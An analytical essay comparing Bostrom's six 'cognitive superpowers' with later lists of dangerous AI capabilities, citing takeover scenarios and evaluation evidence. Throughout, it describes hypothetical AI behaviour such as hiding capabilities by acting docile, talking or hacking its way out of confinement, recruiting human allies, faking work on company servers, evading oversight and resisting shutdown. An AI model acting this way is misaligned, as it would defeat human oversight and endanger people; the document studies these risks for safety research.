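# What the classic lists of AI superpowers leave out

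## The six superpowers on Bostrom's list

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the classic attempt to name the abilities an artificial intelligence would need to take power from humanity. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used "superintelligence" to mean any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. In the sixth chapter, he supposes that superintelligent software exists and for some reason wants to control the world, and he asks whether it could. He answers with a list of six "cognitive superpowers". Readers were proposing additions within months, and much of the debate over those additions is about where power comes from.

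Bostrom listed tasks because he distrusted intelligence scores. If a future AI were shown to have an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know from that number what it could do, since it might be a bundle of tricks for passing intelligence tests. He therefore picked strategically important tasks and proposed describing any system by whether it has the skills to succeed at them.

| Superpower | Skills it covers | Use in a bid for control |
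|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds | Raise its own intelligence, round after round |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals and defeat intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, sway states and organisations |
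| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Seize computing power, break out of confinement, steal money, take over infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technology, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology | Create a military force and a surveillance system, colonise space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buy influence, services and hardware |

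The rows are broad. A critic who proposes forecasting as a seventh superpower will find it already there, under strategizing.

### How super is "super"?

Bostrom says an agent has the superpower of technology research, intelligence amplification or economic productivity only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. He notes that a narrow AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would still have an income about ten thousand times smaller than the rest of the world economy. His wording is looser for strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, where he compares the agent with its strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence and the experts who guard computer systems, respectively. But he then concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time, which makes most sense if the civilisation-wide standard applies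 to all six. On that reading, a system could be better at hacking than any living person and still lack the hacking superpower, because it would be compared with all the world's defenders and their software combined.

The bar is relative because an agent may face opponents. An agent with none needs little. Bostrom argues that a patient and united humanity, starting with no more than its present technology, could eventually settle a large part of the reachable universe. When other agents have conflicting goals, an agent can have an ability and still not get its way.

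Bostrom thought a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but he called it unclear whether a more limited system could have some of them for long without the others. A very large population of human-like digital minds might out-produce the world economy and still be poor at strategy. A specialised engineering AI might design advanced molecular machines and be useless at everything else, although it would then struggle to interpret requests, deal with unexpected faults or get its materials. He also thought that a system good enough at intelligence amplification would have every other intellectual skill within its "indirect reach", meaning that it could develop the skills it lacked.

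Uneven skill has since become familiar in real systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the frontier of machine intelligence as "jagged", citing models that in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". This supports Bostrom's expectation about early systems, but it is weak evidence on the harder question of whether an AI that surpassed all of civilisation in one skill would stay behind in the others for long enough to matter.

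### A takeover in four phases

Bostrom sketches how the six could work together. In the first phase, human researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that can improve its own intelligence, though they do most of the work at first. The second phase begins when the seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement then helps it make the next, so its abilities grow rapidly, and it uses intelligence amplification to gain the other five superpowers. In the third phase, the system uses strategizing to form a long-term plan and hides how capable it has become, perhaps by acting docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It earns or steals money online, buys computing power, and acts in the physical world through hijacked laboratories, paid services or human collaborators. In the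 fourth phase, the system no longer needs secrecy. It might strike with a weapon it has designed through technology research and secretly put in place, or it might start building on such a scale that people lose their habitat.

An AI could carry out much of such a story without superhuman skill. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone to mix the vials that come back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom thinks only the protein design and the later engineering require a superpower. Fooling a stranger on the internet takes ordinary skill, and devising the plan didn't take superhuman skill either, since a human did it.

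Bostrom offers these details as illustration, and expects that a superintelligence would find a better plan than any people can devise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and calls it futile to try to anticipate how a superintelligence might escape control. Any list of abilities calls for the same caution, because it can describe what would be enough on some imaginable route to power but can't rule out routes that nobody has imagined.

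The scenario follows an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. By the end, the agent has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other means large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He suggests that the United States may have been in a position to gain a decisive military advantage in the four years after 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

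An AI could cause a disaster well below that level. One that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. Loss of control requires even less. It means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not it could rule the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names two routes to loss of control, which are advances in deception or persuasion and combined expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. It adds that long-term planning would make matters worse. These are mostly the abilities Bostrom listed eleven years earlier, under other names. Deception has no row of its own in his table, though the whole covert phase depends on it.

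### Skills, belongings and permission

All six superpowers are skills of the mind, so the list leaves out bodies, allies and possessions. Bostrom writes that an agent's ability to shape the future depends on its capital as well as its cleverness, and on how both compare with those of its competitors. But he treats money, helpers and machinery as things an agent can obtain with these skills. It can gain wealth through economic productivity, people through social manipulation, and robots through hacking. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", he says, and one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to do the physical work of the covert phase. He concedes in an endnote that if ingenuity and modelling cannot replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's lead in technology may depend on what laboratory equipment it can access.

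Resources do appear elsewhere in the book, in a list of things that agents with almost any final goal would find worth pursuing: self-preservation, keeping their goals intact, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, compares this list with the six superpowers and notes that some items match closely. The superpower of intelligence amplification corresponds to the goal of cognitive enhancement, and technology research corresponds to technological perfection. Resource acquisition has no close match among the superpowers, though economic productivity comes nearest. Bostrom's agent therefore has a reason to gather resources but no separate ability for it, and has to earn, steal or talk its way to them using the skills in the table.

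A system may also have a skill and not use it. Bostrom closes the chapter by remarking that "could" is different from "would", and the American nuclear monopoly is a fair illustration. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike to keep others from getting the bomb, but the US government did neither.

It helps to distinguish between an AI system's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) and its permission (what people let it do). An AI agent might be able to write working attack code, almost never write any unless a user asks, and run on a machine with no internet connection. Someone who knew only that it could write the code would have a poor idea of the danger.

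*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) spreads the same thought over more factors and writes it as a function:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here P is the system's effective power, c its relevant cognitive capabilities, a its autonomy, and r its access to resources. The authority that people have delegated to the system is d, its coordination and coupling are k, and everything around it, including institutions and controls, is η. The paper gives F no particular form, so nobody can calculate with it, and the paper does not assume that more of any one factor always means more risk. The formula is best read as a list of factors. All six of Bostrom's superpowers would go under c.

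The difference is clearest with permission. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI escapes confinement by persuasion or hacking, so a lack of permission is one more problem for its skills to solve. The 2026 formula treats delegated authority as a separate factor, and people can grant it without the AI using any superpower. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore argues that a system without broad cognitive superiority can still create serious risks through specialised abilities, wide deployment and influence over important decisions.

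### The reading group of 2014

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, ran a weekly online reading group on the book in the autumn it was published. The group reached chapter 6 in November, and in that week's post, *Superintelligence 8*, one of her questions was whether anyone could think of "strategically important narrow cognitive skills beyond those that Bostrom mentions".

One participant suggested novel physics research, which would speed up technology and, in an extreme case, might let a system manipulate physical reality without purpose-built hardware, or escape confinement. The participant admitted that its usefulness depends on what current physics is missing, and nobody has a good bound on that. Another participant set strategy aside and listed fifteen human faculties, partly from a neuroscience textbook, including language processing, the allocation of attention, dreaming, lust and proprioception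 (the sense of where one's own body is). This participant left it to others to work out which might matter in a struggle for power.

Some of the more interesting suggestions came in reply to other questions. One commenter worried more about an AI that ran a fleet of self-driving cars, trains, boats and planes than about one that traded shares, because the first would know how to deal with the physical world. Another argued that a new superintelligence would still need trial and error to turn information into working knowledge, with delays it could not control, and that holders of sensitive military or government information would not share it until trust had grown. Grace's post also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

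These are remarks in a discussion thread, supported only by their plausibility. Still, physical competence, learning from experience and trust are close to what later critics have said the list lacks, and they are much more promising than lust or dreaming. It would be useful to explain why.

### Three tests for an addition

*Is it more than a part of one of the six?* A candidate fails this test if an agent could not have one of the six superpowers without also having the candidate. Empathy, from the list of fifteen faculties, looks like a part of social manipulation, since Bostrom already counts psychological modelling there. The simulation of future events belongs to strategizing. Overlap alone should not disqualify a candidate, because the six also overlap with each other. Benthall points out that hacking and social manipulation are both partly a matter of prediction.

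*Is it hard to obtain by using the six superpowers?* Some things are distinct from the superpowers but easy to get with them. An agent that starts with no money but can do paid work better than everyone else will not stay poor for long, unless somebody stops it from being paid. Laboratory results are a harder case. A better experimenter may need fewer experiments, but cells take time to grow, and somebody has to own the laboratory. The answer may also depend on how strong the superpower is. A persuader who surpassed the rest of civilisation might get things that a merely excellent one cannot.

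*Would lacking it stop or slow a bid for power?* Lacking the ability to dream would not, as far as anyone knows. Lacking a body is a closer call, since the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario has none and manages with one gullible helper, provided that the rest of the scenario works. Slowing counts because Bostrom puts weight on speed. He thinks that an AI project that goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks is unlikely to have a rival close behind. If that progress takes many years, several projects may get there together and none may gain a decisive strategic advantage. A missing ability that delays a system by a week might therefore change nothing, while a five-year delay could give its rivals time to catch up and its makers time to notice.

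## The case that general intelligence supplies the rest

A defender of Bostrom's list can grant that a new AI may have no body, no allies and a poor memory of its earlier work, but argue that it could use the abilities it has to get the ones it lacks, or substitutes for them. If that is right, most proposed additions to the list are unnecessary, because an AI with the six superpowers could acquire or replace them.

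### Skills that build skills

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can already do, from its indirect reach, the skills it could build for itself. He compares three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence can solve problems that no number of ordinary minds could. They would be good at different things, but any of them could eventually invent the others, so their indirect reach is the same. He says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach too, assuming people will one day build some kind of superintelligence.

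On this view, an AI that was very good at programming but bad with people could program itself to have empathy and political judgement. An AI that was very good at strategy but could not write code might instead get human computer scientists to work harder on improving it than on any other system.

This establishes less than it seems to. Humanity might need centuries to get where a superintelligence gets in a month, and the two would still have the same indirect reach. Bostrom treats timing separately, with a formula:

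rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. An AI may be able to build a skill it lacks but still need years to do it if recalcitrance is high. An AI that wants to take power from people also has competitors from the start, and they may not give it that much time.

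### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose mail-order DNA scenario Bostrom retold, and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute colleague Nate Soares make the case more forcefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say it is "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, even if it started with limited resources.

They admit that they have no formal definition of general intelligence. On the book's website, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* gives as evidence for it that people built skyscrapers and moon rockets although human evolution involved neither. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* answers the objection that intelligence is a bundle of skills by arguing that the skills overlap a good deal. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, nobody can say which is smarter, but the comparison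 is easy when one of them is better at two thousand things.

Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust lists of what an AI would need. Nobody can list the moves that the chess program Stockfish will use to beat them, but anyone can predict that it will win. An Aztec warrior who judged a Spanish ship by the number of men it could hold would not have thought of guns. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst surprises in the areas whose rules people understand least, such as biology and the brain. This argument doesn't show how long a surprise takes to prepare, though, and the Spaniards arrived with their guns already made.

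### Four substitutions

The argument can also work without surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ordinary ways an AI could manage without what it lacks. Together with Bostrom's remarks on digital minds, they give four substitutions.

An AI without a robot body can hire people to do physical work. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate where the money might come from with Truth Terminal, a language model that somebody connected to the social network X. It asked for money to rent its own server, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Someone then donated another cryptocurrency, which the model promoted to its followers, and by the time of writing its holdings were worth about $51 million on paper. Where suitable machinery exists, the AI may not need to hire anyone. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* points out that people already drive cars, run factories and perform surgery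 remotely, so a system that could do all remote work could do these things too.

Many copies can make up for limited stamina. An AI agent that loses track of its task after a day's work might still complete a year's project if thousands of copies divided it up and checked one another. Bostrom notes that exact copies of software can run on any available hardware, that processors do not tire, and that copies with the same goal would avoid the quarrels that slow down human organisations. A billion copies might synchronise their memories, so that each knew what the others had learned in the past hour.

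People get good at practical work by doing it for years, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to deduce much of what it needs from existing observations. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about a month. Their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to learn to write DNA for living things of its own design. It would engineer its devices with enough margin for error to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

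Their best evidence is protein folding. In 2006, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of some carefully chosen, easy proteins. Sceptics thought even that might be impossible or take very long. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of almost all proteins, including the hard ones.

Money can replace loyalty. A human conspirator needs people who believe in the cause and keep it secret. An AI could use copies of itself as the inner circle and pay strangers for errands whose purpose they never learn, such as mixing the contents of some vials.

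### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Most of this supposes a mind far beyond any human one. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that the danger doesn't depend on that. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He then asks how many copies its makers could run:

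10^30 operations to train ÷ 10^14 operations per second to run = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until they numbered in the billions.

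Both inputs come from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and changing either one changes the number of copies proportionally. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, which raises the total. But he also assumed a training run that used relatively little computing power, and he says that central figures for both would give more copies.

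Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People could switch off the AIs' servers, but he argues that the AIs would recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AIs a safe place to work, which he calls an "AI headquarters". The AIs might also stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work.

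Karnofsky says he is assuming the AIs would cooperate with one another against people. He also assumes, less explicitly, that each of the 300 million copies has the abilities a person needs to hold down a remote job, such as learning the work, remembering it next month and recovering from mistakes. Critics say Bostrom left out several of these abilities. If the argument works, human-level AIs don't need superpowers, but it doesn't follow that AIs without those ordinary abilities could make up for lacking them through numbers.

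Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly grants its AI some abilities from the start. Its second part tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. Unlike its predecessors, Sable has a lasting memory, which lets it learn on the job, and it thinks better the more machines it runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?* that their argument doesn't depend on these details, and they sketch other beginnings. In one, there is no breakthrough, and AIs spread through the economy until one day they can do without people.

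### Time, data and cooperation

Each substitution uses up some resource, so an AI with a week to act, an AI in hiding and an AI with decades to spare could not all make the same ones.

| Substitution | In a hurry | In secret | With years to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired people for a body | Enough for errands, too few to run an economy | Works for small jobs that look normal | Works, and robots may gradually reduce the need |
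| Copies for stamina | Works if the computers are already available and the task divides up | Hard to hide on a large scale, except inside the owner's own data centres | Works, perhaps with diminishing returns |
| Research for experience | Works where existing data hold the answer | Leaves simulation and small bought-in experiments | Works |
| Money for loyalty | Works for single errands | Works until somebody talks | Gets riskier until the AI needs fewer people |

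The first row is more limiting than it looks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, who keep up the mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI that killed those people would soon stop running. Bostrom's AI needs only one accomplice because that person helps it make self-replicating machinery, which then replaces everyone else. The fast, secret version of the argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether research can replace experience.

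Yudkowsky and Soares take this problem seriously. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare thinking faster with buying a faster vehicle. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times quicker. In general, if a share p of the work is thinking and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

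1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up two thirds of a project's time, making it 10,000 times faster makes the whole project slightly less than three times faster. People who argue that general intelligence is enough reply that it also reduces the time spent waiting. A clever enough experimenter could find the answer in old data, run many rough tests in parallel, combine several tests in one, or build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

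These are real techniques, but the examples are less impressive than the claim. The Human Genome Project, which they offer as a case of clever people attacking bottlenecks, took thirteen years instead of the expected fifteen. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades. It is good evidence that AI can get far more out of existing data than sceptics expect, but weaker evidence about problems for which nobody has collected the data. Lee suspects that chip-making is such a problem. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on that work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general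 AI could learn it by trial and error, but both would take time and access to the factories.

No one knows how much sooner a physical technology would arrive if a large number of AIs worked on developing it. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research institute Epoch AI could think of only one person who had publicly worked this out, Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that could double in size in a matter of weeks.

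Adding copies of an AI runs into a different limit, which is diminishing returns. Katja Grace remarked in *Superintelligence 5*, another post from her reading group, that ten people looking for a fact on the internet would find it only a little sooner than one. A commenter there estimated that important discoveries per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others thought scientists had made the easy discoveries first. The data were too informal to settle which explanation was right. Copies that share memories and goals might avoid the organisational problems, but they would still face the harder discoveries.

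Truth Terminal is a poor model for how an AI could fund a secret plot. A person set it up, and it grew rich by being famous. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most of its fortune would disappear if it started selling. A paid stranger is enough for one errand, but a long plan needs more helpers, and each of them might work out who the employer is and tell someone.

An AI that can wait doesn't have to hide much. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people build AIs in enormous numbers because it is profitable, and give them work throughout the economy, perhaps including control of military drones. The AIs mostly behave well and conceal only their intentions. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that AI managers directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, and that robots building robots would at first take about a year to double their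 number. Growth like that would openly give AIs the physical means they lack. But governments, companies and workers would have to go along with it, and the AI would have to keep its goals while its makers retrained or replaced it.

### What would count against it

Bostrom expected early AIs to have gaps, so the uneven skills of present systems don't refute indirect reach. Stronger evidence against it would be an AI that was clearly better than all human researchers at AI research but still lacked some important skill several years later, even though the AI and its makers had seriously tried to add it. Karnofsky's argument would be weaker if the output of AI workers levelled off as their numbers grew, or if copies in large groups kept failing to cooperate.

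Cotra suggests tracking AI's progress on physical work by how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. If AI kept getting better at thinking but still depended on tens of millions of people, intelligence would not be supplying the physical labor. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, though complete stagnation in general-purpose robotics over the next couple of years would make her expect the robot route to take longer. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, but he would change his mind if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots grew quickly.

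Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is harder to test because it is about superintelligence, so the failure of any lesser system is consistent with it. But they count AlphaFold, a narrow program, as evidence for it. By the same reasoning, if much stronger AIs kept having to wait for experiments in fields with little data, that should count against the claim.

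## The case that the list leaves out separate capabilities

An AI would have to take the initiative to hire people for physical work, divide a long job among copies of itself or pay strangers to run errands. It might be the world's best engineer and best hacker and still do nothing with either skill until a person gave it a task. Such an AI would never set out to use the skills it had to build the ones it lacked, however much it could do through other people and its copies.

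People who think Bostrom's omissions matter argue that some abilities are bottlenecks, meaning that other abilities can't make up for a shortage of them. A burglar who can open any lock but can't tell whether anyone is home gains little from more practice on locks. Since 2021 researchers have drawn up several new lists of abilities that could make an AI dangerous, and their additions give some idea of where the bottlenecks might be.

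### Acting on a plan and understanding power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, broke the worry about AI takeover into six premises and gave each a probability. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with three properties, which he called advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

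Advanced capability resembles Bostrom's list, but with a lower threshold. The system has to outperform the best humans, rather than all of civilisation, at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo does this, but a program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the game, so it lacks strategic awareness, which is a reasonably accurate understanding of the effects of gaining and keeping power. A system with strategic awareness could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

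Bostrom took planning and strategic awareness for granted when he supposed an AI that wanted to control the world. Carlsmith had to spell them out because he was estimating how likely people are to build such an AI. An AI would seek power as a means to its goals only if it pursued goals and understood what power could do for them. Carlsmith gave about a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, but he thought the economy might make little use of them. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and people might avoid building AIs with these abilities because they are risky. On the other hand, planning agents are useful, and building them may turn out to be the most efficient way to get other skills.

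So a system could have every skill on Bostrom's list without being an agent. This may not be much of a bottleneck, though, since a developer can often turn an adviser into an agent by letting it act on its own advice, and companies already do this routinely.

Drawing partly on Bostrom's superpowers, Carlsmith also discusses eleven factors that would affect whether an AI's bid for power succeeded. Several, including computing power, money, human labour and automated infrastructure, depend as much on the world as on the AI. For example, the number of robots an AI could hijack depends on how many robots people have built. He included the factors partly to show that even a very capable system might try for power and fail.

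### From an argument to a test programme

Most of the later lists come from people who had actual models to examine. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They chose most of the nine because these capabilities are useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and others because they would help an AI with the wrong goals evade its overseers. They deliberately left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet.

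Their list also covers misuse by people, so a model counts as able to acquire weapons if it can give someone workable instructions for making one. A terrorist who uses such a model supplies his own goals, physical labor and accomplices. Shevlane and colleagues add that users, paid workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks, which concedes much of the argument from substitution.

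Situational awareness, in their sense, includes knowing which company trained the model, where its servers are, and whether it is being tested. That differs from Carlsmith's strategic awareness, which concerns the uses of power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated his argument with situational awareness in place of strategic awareness, and later lists have mostly used the newer term. Situational awareness matters to testers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test.

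Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It included a table of capabilities that, in certain combinations, might let an AI undermine human control. OpenAI had run or commissioned tests for all of them before releasing its o1 models. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists seven: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The table no longer includes AI development and offensive hacking. The text still mentions cyberattacks as a way for an AI to stop people from regaining control, and a separate section covers them, so the change may be mostly in layout.

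*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, has a list closer to Bostrom's: agency, oversight evasion, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing power, cyberattacks, and AI research. The second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps all six, but it changes "heavily" to "partly" in describing how much assessing the risk of losing control depends on such capabilities. It also gives more space to people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, and to AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

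In the table below, "partly" means that a capability appears in the definition of another. Carlsmith's column covers only the three properties he requires.

| Capability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Safety report 2026 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strategy and planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
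| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technology research | Yes | Yes | Weapons only | No | No |
| Earning money | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Assumed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness of its situation | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theory of mind | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Evading oversight | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
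| Copying itself to other computers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Physical skill | No | No | No | No | No |
| Learning on the job | No | No | No | No | No |
| Building coalitions | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Being hard to trick or exploit | No | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" can stand for very different levels of skill in different columns. Bostrom compares an AI with the rest of civilisation, and Carlsmith compares it with the best humans. Shevlane and colleagues mostly ask whether a model has a capability at all. The 2026 safety report notes that experts disagree on what level or combination of capabilities would be enough.

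### Which additions are really new

Several additions are combinations or parts of the superpowers. Shevlane and colleagues describe self-proliferation as breaking out by exploiting a software flaw or corrupting an engineer, earning money, and using it to rent computers on which to run more AI systems. Bostrom would have called these hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity. Self-proliferation is worth testing for because it shows whether a model can combine these skills, but an AI with all six superpowers would already be able to self-proliferate. Theory of mind and the basic skills of deception are parts of social manipulation.

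Autonomous action and situational awareness are more plausibly separate capabilities. An AI could be superhuman at designing molecules and have no information about itself. If it also had the strategic superpower and a reason to look, it could probably find out who made it and where its servers were. Telling a test from real use is harder, because test writers try to make the two look alike.

Technology research has almost disappeared from the newer lists, although Bostrom's AI relies on it for its final strike. Bostrom asked what would be enough to take control of the world, while the newer lists are mostly meant to warn developers and governments that they might lose control of a system. An AI that had evaded its overseers and copied itself to thousands of computers might be impossible to bring back under control, even if it had invented nothing. Carlsmith comes closer to Bostrom's question,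 but he says he leaned towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. An ability's absence from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant for gaining power.

The last four rows are nearly empty. The sources mention physical skill only indirectly. Carlsmith treats robots as machinery an AI might take over, and Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that assembles a biological weapon "with human assistance". Carlsmith says that his agentic planners need not be able to learn while in use. The ideal planner in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* handles new situations without much trial and error, which is almost the opposite of learning while in use.

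Political strategy is the listed capability closest to coalition-building, since it involves gaining influence among many actors. Carlsmith also thinks that AIs with different goals might coordinate against people, but none of the lists includes the ability to make a promise that others have reason to believe.

Shevlane and colleagues want to know whether a model can evade detection and adjust its plans to opponents. They also want tests of whether it resists users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities, but they count that as alignment and leave it out of their list of nine capabilities. The second Singapore Consensus cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safety guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems, and it treats such weaknesses as a danger to the public. They could also be a handicap for an AI trying to seize power.

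Physical skill, learning on the job and coalition-building may be missing from the list because they are hard to test. Developers usually test a single piece of software for a short time, and these abilities depend on a body, years of experience or allies.

The overlap between the lists is also less impressive than it looks, because they share authors. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, chaired the safety report and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. The Singapore Consensus also cites the safety report for its own list.

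### How good the evidence is

Whether real systems have these abilities is a separate question. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to assess four systemic risks, and loss of control is among them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the evidence behind that concern. It draws eight properties from published accounts of how people might lose control, including Carlsmith's. It covers 19 studies, favouring influential ones, and assesses each study on every property it deals with, for a total of 25 assessments.

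Three of the authors independently scored each assessment on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to, such as deception rather than the repetition of familiar text. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property or only part of it, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled most disagreements.

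A study's evidence was rated "speculative" if it received even one score of "insufficient". Otherwise, two or three scores of "caution" made the evidence "weakly plausible" if the study found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not. Two or three scores of "reasonable" made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" instead. Uuk and colleagues then weighed the studies of each property together and estimated how the verdict would change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

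| Property | Meaning | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter to more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursues goals and carries out plans autonomously | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creates and maintains copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a wrong goal that gave good results in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
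| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in the way training rewards it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Tries to resist shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows and uses facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
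| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to reach some end | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues grade the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The grade measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Even a property that every AI system had would get a low grade if researchers had tested it badly. The grade also doesn't mean that the systems have enough of a property to be dangerous. The studies of agency, for instance, show AI completing coding and other technical tasks without help, and Uuk and colleagues regard any conclusion about dangerous work as an inference from those results.

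No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that nobody could responsibly run such a study for the most dangerous properties. Proving that an AI can spread across the internet and survive a determined effort to remove it would require letting it try to do so.

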